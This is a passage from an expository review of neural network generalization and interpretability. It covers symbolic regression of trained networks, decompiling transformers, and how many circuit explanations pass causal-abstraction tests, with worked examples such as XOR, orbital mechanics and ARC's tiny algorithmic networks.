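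In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric result but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. To see why, suppose the training inputs are t = −1 and t = 1, and the new input is t = 0, which lies between them. If we record each input as the pair (t, t²), the training points become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the new point becomes (0, 0), which is no longer on the line between them, although the input itself has not changed. Similarly, a few underlying quantities can look high-dimensional when many units encode them.

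He tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. He trained a second network to compress the 128 activations in the last hidden layer into a few numbers and then restore them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep almost the same accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

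However, whether an image fell inside the hull did not matter much. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell outside it, and an image's distance to the nearest training example predicted better than the hull did whether the network would classify it correctly. The network usually did well on images outside the hull that were close to an example, and worse on images inside it that were far from any example. Bonnasse-Gahot considers this typical of *local generalization*, in which a network works near its training examples and gets worse with distance.

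Distance is a more useful measure than the hull, but it depends on the space where it is measured. Bonnasse-Gahot's test images came from the same source as the training images, and he measured distance mostly inside the trained network. Distances measured there could be misleading for inputs from a different source, because training may have removed a difference that matters. For example, a copy of BERT that relies on shared words might produce nearly the same activations for a swapped sentence pair as for a pair where the second sentence follows from the first. The swapped pair would then be close to the training examples in activation space, but the copy would still get it wrong.

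## Attempts to turn a trained network into a formula

Researchers have tried to replace trained networks with explicit rules, formulas or programs because a correct formula, such as Newton's law of gravity, holds well beyond the data used to find it. A network that works near its training examples may fail far from them. A replacement that matches the network can still be wrong about the system that produced the training data, and sometimes one that describes the system correctly doesn't match the network.

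### Rules for regions of the input

Early work on rule extraction produced rules such as "if the input lies in this region, this linear equation gives the price". Most methods located the region from the training data or from outputs sampled from the network. In *利用 preimage 分析萃取規則之實作*, 蔡 (2009) argues that such rules are doubtful for untested inputs, and instead derives rules from the weights using preimage analysis. The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it.

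One of the examples is a network with two tanh units. Its three inputs are each −1 or 1, and it should return 1 if an odd number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. With rounded weights, it computes

y = 18.589 tanh(0.4s) − 30.717 tanh(0.2s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

This gives the right answer for all eight inputs. Solving y = 1 gives s = −3, s = 1 and s ≈ 1.59, so the preimage of 1 consists of three parallel planes. None of the eight inputs lies on the third plane, so a rule based on those inputs would have missed it.

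The calculation is easy because both units respond to the same sum. Ordinary training usually produces units that respond to different combinations of the inputs, which makes the preimages much more complex.

### How symbolic regression chooses a formula

*Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits a table of numbers, such as measurements or a network's outputs. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) uses it to approximate the output of a trained particle-jet classifier in terms of known physical quantities.

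The user first chooses the variables and the operations that may appear, such as addition, multiplication and sine. The program generates candidate formulas, fits the constants in each and measures the error. It then alters and recombines the better candidates, and repeats this many times. Each variable, constant and operation adds to a formula's complexity, so 3x + a scores five. The program returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and someone has to choose from this list. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest value of

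−Δ log(error) / Δ complexity

where Δ is the change from the next simpler formula on the list. A longer formula wins only if it reduces the error by a large enough factor.

Suppose the true relation is sin x and the data cover only the range from −0.5 to 0.5:

| Formula | Complexity | Average error in the range | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.005 | 3 |
| sin x | 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| x − x³/6 | 9 | 0.00004 | −1.5 |

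Within the range, sin x and x − x³/6 never differ by more than about 0.00026. If the data are off by 0.001, both formulas fit about equally well, and the search returns sin x because its complexity penalty is smaller. That is the right answer here, but the search would also return sin x if the cubic were the true law. If the user had left sine off the list of operations, the search would return something like the cubic. The choice between the two formulas therefore depends on prior knowledge, for example that x is an angle.

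More data can help if the errors are random. With independent errors of 0.001, about a thousand measurements would begin to separate these two formulas. But a network's approximation error is the same each time a query is repeated, so it doesn't average out.

At x = 3, neither formula describes the network, although one of them describes the system perfectly. A ReLU network that fitted the sine well would continue beyond x = 0.5 in nearly a straight line, as described earlier, and return about 2.7 at x = 3.

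Published results contain similar cases. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists the formulas that several programs returned for the same benchmark equations. For one equation, a program called SeTGAP returned a formula containing the factor x₁ (for positive x₁). In its place, the widely used program PySR returned

2.535 · exp(tan(1.058 cos(2.528 tanh(2/x₁))))

This expression is about 5.1 at x₁ = 5 and 9.7 at x₁ = 10, so it approximates x₁ fairly well there, but it never exceeds 15, no matter how large x₁ becomes. On another equation, PySR found a short formula that agrees almost exactly with SeTGAP's.

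### Force laws from a graph network

Symbolic regression becomes impractical with many variables, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially. Cranmer and colleagues avoided this by training a network whose parts they could analyse separately. They simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel each other, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network computes a "message" for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

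If each of the two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means checking 10^18 combinations, while searching for them separately means checking only two billion formulas.

Nothing forces a message to be a force, because the second part can decode whatever the first part encodes. Cranmer and colleagues therefore compared a network whose messages contained 100 numbers with networks that had to use fewer. One version allowed only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, and another kept all 100 but penalised their size, which pushes most of them towards zero. For the two or three most variable numbers in the messages, the table shows how much of their variation the true forces explained, where 1 is a perfect fit:

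| Simulated force | 100 numbers | One number per dimension | 100 numbers with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r, two dimensions | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

For the springs, symbolic regression on the main message number gave roughly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), where Δx and Δy are the separations along each axis. This is the force of a spring with rest length 1, measured along a slanted direction, and the second part of the network can undo the slant. For the 1/r² force it gave m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³. This formula correctly omits the mass of the accelerating particle, which cancels when we divide the force by it.

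These are real recoveries, but the researchers had supplied much of the physics. They built in the assumptions that particles interact in pairs and that the effects add up, and they gave the search the distance r as a ready-made variable. The best-performing restriction also used the number of dimensions. Even so, the search sometimes failed, especially for networks with unrestricted messages, and the researchers could recognise a failure because they knew the law.

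They also tried a problem with no known formula: predicting how dense the matter is around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. Their new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. To test it outside the fitted range, they removed the 20% of clumps with the densest surroundings and repeated the whole procedure. The search returned a formula of the same form.

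| | Average error on training clumps | Average error on the removed clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula matched the simulation slightly less well than the network did on familiar clumps and much better on the removed ones. It was therefore a poor description of the network on the removed clumps. This result comes from one dataset, and the researchers chose which clumps to remove by the density to be predicted, so the removed clumps may have overlapped with the training clumps in their other properties. *SymTorch* (2026), which introduces software for extracting formulas from parts of a network, reports that its formulas for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, also predicted better than the original network.

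### Orbits without Newton's law

In Cranmer and colleagues' experiment, the architecture already resembled the physics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose transformer with no such structure, trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. The transformer's predictions on new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

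Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r². To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the true force and had it predict the force elsewhere. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples. For our solar system, they supplied the force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

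They then trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each, and used PySR to look for a formula relating its predictions to the true masses and distances. They repeated the search on five random samples of test points:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
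| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

To check the procedure, they replaced the transformer with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for this. All five samples came from one network with fixed weights, so the formulas can't each be its law. More likely, no short formula in these variables fits the network's predictions well. If the masses are in solar units, one of formulas 2 and 5 is almost constant, because it depends only on the planet's mass, which is at most a thousandth of the Sun's. It is much safer to conclude only that the transformer's predictions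 did not yield Newton's law.

The comparison with the simple method is also somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could barely infer it from the trajectory, while the simple method was given it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from each test orbit in the further training. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses noticeably affect the motion. The search then gave the formula m₁/e^r, which is still wrong.

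*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of adjustable numbers. These numbers were initially random, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained model, a linear formula could reconstruct the coordinates from those numbers with a fit of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A network that represents positions imprecisely can't accurately compute distances, or the force that depends on them.

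Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the raw coordinates, adding random noise to the inputs to make the models tolerate their own errors. Predictions improved, but whether the force appeared inside the network depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a linear formula recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well.

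The network with the longer history had effectively found Johannes Kepler's description, in which planets move along ellipses, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the network that represented forces. Both descriptions are correct for a single planet. If another body disturbs the planet, its orbit is no longer an ellipse, but Newton's law still gives the force from each body. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalize better to such situations but didn't test this.

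Their result shows that a general-purpose transformer can represent the force without graph-like structure, but someone still had to know that two positions were enough. The star's mass was the same in every simulated system, so the network didn't have to learn how the force depends on mass. Finding the force among the activations also required knowing what to look for. They did not extract a formula, but they suggest symbolic regression as one way to do so.

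### Reading a formula from the weights

All these searches start from a network's outputs or activations at sampled inputs. The University of Mannheim's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* project page describes avoiding sampling by training a second network to translate the first network's weights into a formula. In *xRAI*, Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt (2020) did this for two families of functions. For polynomials, they generated 50,000 random cubics, trained a small network on each, then trained an "interpretation network" to output each cubic's coefficients from the weights of the network trained on it.

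| Family | Measure | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false functions | Share of truth-table entries correct | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| | Same, with random guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cubic polynomials | Average error of the output | 2.43 | 3.47 | 4.91 |
| | Same, with random coefficients | 14.94 | 16.55 | 18.97 |

The polynomials had coefficients between −10 and 10 and inputs between −1 and 1, so these errors are far from exact recovery. A true/false function of six variables has only 64 possible inputs, so anyone can find out what the network computes by trying them all, without reading the weights.

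Bartelt and colleagues instead wanted to recover the function that the small network *was supposed to learn*, and their formulas were on average closer to it than the small networks were. This helps in working out what a developer intended, but not in finding faults. If a network trained on a cubic had picked up a narrow peak, the interpretation network could still only return a cubic. The user must also know the right family of functions in advance, and Bartelt and colleagues acknowledge that the method's value in realistic settings depends on which family is chosen.

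### Networks designed to become formulas

Another approach is to design the network so that its parts are readable. In a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*, each connection applies its own adjustable curve to a single number, and each unit only adds its inputs. A person can plot each curve and, if it looks like a sine or a parabola, replace it with the exact function.

The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that additions and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function on a cube. For example, the product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which uses only sums and squares. But the one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could recognise them. Every connection also has the sine problem, because the training data determine its curve only over the range of values that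 reach it.

Other designs use familiar functions from the start. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) studies networks whose activation functions come from a list the user chooses, such as sines and exponentials. Ratios of polynomials between the layers represent products and division. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a network that can represent y = 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1 in two layers. One unit computes the sine, a connection multiplies it by x₂, and the output doubles the result and adds 1. Training drives unneeded units to exactly zero. The method then extracts candidate formulas, selects one and searches for a shorter version with the same accuracy.

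A formula obtained by writing out such a network necessarily matches the network, but the network may still misrepresent the system that produced the data. For example, if the data cover only the range −0.5 to 0.5, a network made of sines and one made of polynomials can both fit the data yet yield different formulas, each faithful to its own network.

*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) fits a smooth network to the data, then uses the network's exact derivatives to split the search for a formula into easier parts. For instance, if changing y never affects the slope along x, the function is a sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, and the method can search for each part separately. This test is unreliable if the fitted network's slopes are inaccurate.

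### Programs instead of equations

For networks that process text or other sequences, a short program may be a better description than an equation. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Its programs operate on whole sequences and use *selectors*, which correspond to the transformer's attention and specify which positions each position takes information from. For example, a program can reverse a sequence of n symbols with one selector that matches each position i with position n + 1 − i. The program then copies the symbol at position n + 1 − i to position i.

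The compiler Tracr turns such programs into weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does the reverse. It first rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP-like program, then searches for the smallest part of that program that still reproduces the transformer's behaviour. For small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages, the result was often short and readable.

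The reversal program works for sequences of any length. Researchers have conjectured that if a short RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. The decompiled models partly support this conjecture, because some transformers that worked on longer inputs did contain simple RASP programs. A transformer that fails on longer inputs may have no such program to recover.

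Researchers can test these methods on compiled transformers, and one collection contains 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4. However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers contain only the components the program needs and use "hard" attention, which picks out positions instead of blending information from many. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce either feature, so a method that recovers every compiled program could still fail on a trained network. To narrow this difference, researchers have converted compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

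## Experiments on networks small enough to list every explanation

A program can match all of a transformer's outputs but compute them differently. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe the computation itself, so their explanations specify an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. If a network has only a few units, researchers can list every candidate explanation, and often thousands of them pass the field's tests.

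### Two tests for an explanation

A network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, is enough to show both tests. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true:

u = ReLU(A + B), v = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = u − 2v

| A, B | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We read any output above ½ as "true". A natural explanation is that u stands for "A or B", v stands for "A and B", and the network outputs "true" when the first holds and the second doesn't.

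The circuit test runs part of the network alone and compares its outputs with the full network's. The *circuit error* is the share of input combinations on which they differ. Without v, the network gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are true, so the circuit error is ¼ and the circuit must include both units.

The second test checks whether the algorithm's variables respond to changes as the network does. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input, the source, and records a unit's activation. It then runs the network on another input, the base, with that unit set to the recorded value. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two answers. Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 0), and we swap u. The network now has u = 0 and v = 1, so it outputs −2, which means "false". In the algorithm, "A or B" becomes false while "A and B" stays true,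 so the answer is also "false".

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Here the explanation is correct on all 16 pairs for both u and v. An algorithm that passes this test for every variable is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It predicts the network's output both normally and after an intervention.

The test can reject an explanation that gives the right outputs. Suppose we claim that u holds the number of true inputs, and that the network outputs "true" when this number is one. If we copy u from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the network outputs 2, which means "true", but the claimed algorithm has a count of two and outputs "false". The network and the algorithm agree on only 11 of the 16 pairs. The claim passes if we instead say that u and v hold the count together, because copying both units replaces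 the whole hidden layer. So even this network has two perfect explanations, although they are arguably the same one, since the values of "A or B" and "A and B" determine the count.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made such counts systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tested every circuit in it and found 85 with zero error. For each one, they listed every way to label the units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

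They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could hold its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, after removing mappings contained in others. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, and a single algorithm could map onto several sets of units.

The numbers rose steeply when they trained many networks of different widths on single logic gates:

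| Method | Median at 2 units per layer | Median at 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start from circuits, then interpret them | 38 | 910,000 |
| Start from algorithms, then locate them | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks in which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

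In networks with three units per layer, both counts fell significantly as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, with no detectable change beyond that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network that computes more gates should use its units more efficiently, leaving fewer spare components for alternative explanations.

### How different the explanations are

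Some of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit. The first two agree on the gate for every hidden unit and differ only in the final gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. P is true when the two inputs are equal, and Q is true unless both inputs are true. The two final gates disagree only when P and Q are both false, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be unequal and both true.

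If we treat interpretations as the same when they give every unit the same value on all four inputs, only six of the 24 are distinct. These six differ in where they draw the line between false and true. Each hidden unit in the circuit has three levels of activation, so someone who must label every level either 0 or 1 can draw that line in either of two places. Someone who could use three labels wouldn't have to choose.

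Interchange interventions are stricter, because a swap can create combinations that never occur on normal inputs. This probably explains part of the gap between the two methods' counts. In the same example network, only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 mappings in total. Counting formulas that differ only in notation as one leaves two formulas and six mappings. These mappings still differ in location, since either of two first-layer units can serve as "A or B".

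The tiny input domain clearly contributes. A circuit that computes XOR has to get only four yes-or-no answers right, and there are only 16 possible truth tables with two inputs. To see what else affects the counts, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training:

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
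| Perfect mappings of algorithms | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Noise removed almost half of the circuits but made the rest more ambiguous, and it had no detectable effect on the mappings. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a logic gate, and these also had multiple explanations.

A test on images of handwritten digits suggests that the four-input domain isn't the only reason so many circuits are valid. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell 0 from 1, with layers that narrow from 784 inputs to three units. They isolated the last part, which has three layers of three units and one output, and fed it the activations that the training images produced. It contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could connect to each of these, so if the first part contains one,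 the whole network has at least 3,209.

The inputs in this test are much more varied than four pairs of bits, but the network still only answers one easy yes-or-no question. The researchers also checked the circuits on images the network had trained on. A wider set of images might rule out many of the 3,209 circuits, but nobody has shown how many.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly don't have to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

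This reply works best when no experiment could separate the explanations, because it is then hard to say what they disagree about. It works less well when two explanations place the step "A or B" in different units. An engineer who wants to disable that step by removing one unit needs to know which explanation is right, or whether the network keeps a spare copy. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't reliably settle this. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

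Researchers cannot list every circuit in larger networks, so they usually report the one their method returns. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that different reasonable settings produced different circuits for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mahale also describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third that found both partly correct.

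### When any algorithm fits any network

In the examples so far, each variable has occupied particular units, but training often spreads several variables over the same units across a whole layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. In earlier work, researchers had failed to match this algorithm's variables to sets of units in the network, but succeeded after rotating the space of activations.

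The rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. To perform an interchange intervention, the researcher swaps some of these coordinates, converts back and lets the network continue. The map makes the test more flexible, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that too much flexibility makes it worthless. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task, under these conditions:

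- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as the set of all finite texts does.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

For example, suppose a layer in a network that computes XOR has four different activation patterns, one for each input, and no other structure. An unrestricted map can label each pattern with its own A and B. If we copy A from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), the labels become (1, 1). The inverse map turns these labels into the pattern for (1, 1), and the network correctly outputs 0. The layer therefore passes the test for an algorithm that stores A and B separately.

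The network can also pass for an algorithm with the variables "A or B" and "A and B". A swap may make "A or B" false and "A and B" true, a combination that no real input produces. The map can assign this combination to any activations that produce the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map is a lookup table filled in with full knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

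The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using small reversible networks for the non-linear ones. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps aligned the pair-comparing algorithm much less well with the third layer than with earlier ones. Non-linear maps aligned it nearly perfectly with every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores these comparisons would thus depend on the type of map.

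They then tried the method on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached over 80% interchange accuracy on the same task. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

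The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it does not cover these untrained models. This makes the result more damaging. A model that can't choose the right name has no working algorithm for choosing it, so the map must have supplied part of the computation.

Two findings limit the scope of this problem. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data, interchange accuracy was low, so the map had not captured a general rule about names. In the task with pairs, accuracy for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that weren't powerful enough.

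### Why researchers restrict the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if the definition is loose enough. They agree that under their own minimal definition, a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation.

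Geiger and colleagues argue that people almost never want to explain just a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and instead want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child is shown two pairs of pictures and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child decides whether each pair matches and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows instead of pictures. A lookup table of the child's answers would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that use a system's own way of encoding information, since only these are likely to help with new inputs.

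Researchers usually allow only linear maps, for two decent reasons. First, each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, so it can use a linearly encoded variable directly. Second, a linear map can't relabel patterns arbitrarily. In the XOR example, it can swap A correctly if flipping A shifts the activations by the same amount whatever B is, but four arbitrary patterns won't have this property.

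The language-model experiment also gives some support for restricting the maps to linear ones. For the model with 410 million weights, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear restriction, but that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn some of the task.

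Networks don't always encode variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activations encoded the symbol, and their size encoded its position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linearly encoded variable in a pre-trained large language model, but that may be partly because researchers often look only for linear encodings. Linear encoding is a reasonable working assumption about particular networks, and a map that relies on it but fails on new inputs is evidence against it for the network being studied.

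### Addition as rotation

Despite these problems, researchers have explained some small networks in detail. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists modular addition among the tasks on which earlier work aimed at full understanding. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.

Trigonometry offers an exact way to do this with multiplication and addition. Give each hour an angle of 30° times its number, so that 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Adding the hours then means adding the angles, and standard identities do this from the sines and cosines:

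cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° · cos 150° + cos 270° · sin 150° = 0.866 + 0 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. To choose an answer, the algorithm scores each hour c as cos(30° · (9 + 5 − c)). The score is 1 for c = 2, but 0.866 for both 1 and 3, so a small error could change the answer.

Adding a second rotation at a different speed widens the margin between the right answer and the best wrong answers. At 150° per hour, the hours 1 and 3 score −0.866, and their total over both speeds is 0. The right answer now scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1, so the margin grows from 0.134 to 1. Either speed alone also gets all 144 sums right, so we can't tell from the answers which one a network uses. We could instead check which waves appear in its activations.

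This kind of explanation also covers inputs absent from training, because the identities hold for every pair of hours. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and co-authors as suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize as algorithmic structure gradually replaces memorised answers.

### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

ARC's collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest it has studied in depth has 432 weights, and ARC does not fully understand it.

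ARC's standard for understanding is stricter than interchange accuracy. An explanation has to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. The estimate doesn't have to be a guaranteed bound, as it does in the compact proofs described earlier. ARC judges the estimate in two ways, and the practical one is whether it is as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would be for the same amount of computing.

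The other, *surprise accounting*, defines full understanding by counting, in bits, how much remains unexpected. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation depends on adds one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Any part of the network's accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising also adds to the total. An explanation is complete when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Listing coincidences is therefore enough only if training had to produce that many.

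ARC has worked most on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and feed their hidden units back into themselves at each step. For two numbers, x₀ and x₁, ARC built a perfect version by hand with two hidden units. After the first number, the units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

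The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is the negative of that. For the numbers 4 and 7, the scores are 3 and −3, so the network picks the first position, which is correct because 4 is the smaller number.

The trained network has ten weights and works in nearly the same way, but it makes an error about once in 13,000 inputs. On two of its linear pieces, the two numbers should have equal influence on the output, but their influence differs by about one part in 2,048. ARC derived the error rate from this with a few calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing the influence of the two numbers on other pieces, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of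 optimization that selected the network.

This analysis checked the linear pieces one by one. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC no longer considered that adequate, so it used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The two resulting estimates use different amounts of computing and are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC's standard doesn't require a single correct explanation, which avoids part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues found.

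The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units approximately do. One holds the largest number before the current step (or zero, if none was positive), and another holds how much the current number raised that maximum. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the first unit's values are 0, 3, 5 and the second's are 3, 2, 0. The other three also track maximums, but two of them leave out one of the recent numbers.

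Leaving out one number is useful because the maximum drops only if the missing number was the largest. Using this idea, ARC designed a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the designed one. Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, and the small errors in describing each unit add up. ARC had a plausible algorithm for the task and a partial account of the trained network, but could not use them to estimate that network's accuracy well.

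The partial account may be enough for a researcher who needs to know only roughly how this network works. ARC defends the stricter standard by arguing that large language models can easily perform these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to explain a few hundred weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk on the collection, Hilton (2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

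## Experiments that test an explanation on new inputs

ARC tries to explain a network by reasoning from its weights, but most explanations of larger networks also depend on a sample of inputs. Researchers choose a circuit by measuring which components matter on a set of examples, and they find the main patterns in a layer by recording its activations on another set. An explanation made this way can fit its sample and fail on other inputs, just as a trained network can. If the explanation is a model that can run, anyone can test it by running it and the original network on new inputs and comparing the outputs.

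### A bracket matcher in four dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this test on small transformers they had trained on nested brackets, such as ([]){}. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, and the *depth* at any point is the number of open brackets. The 200,000 training sentences used 20 types of bracket and never went deeper than 10. The models always closed distant brackets correctly in new sentences that had a familiar pattern of opening and closing but different types of bracket. They were almost always right when the pattern was unfamiliar, and right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

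The models have two layers. The first seems to compute the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the bracket that needs closing through *attention*. The second layer computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it can read from, then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

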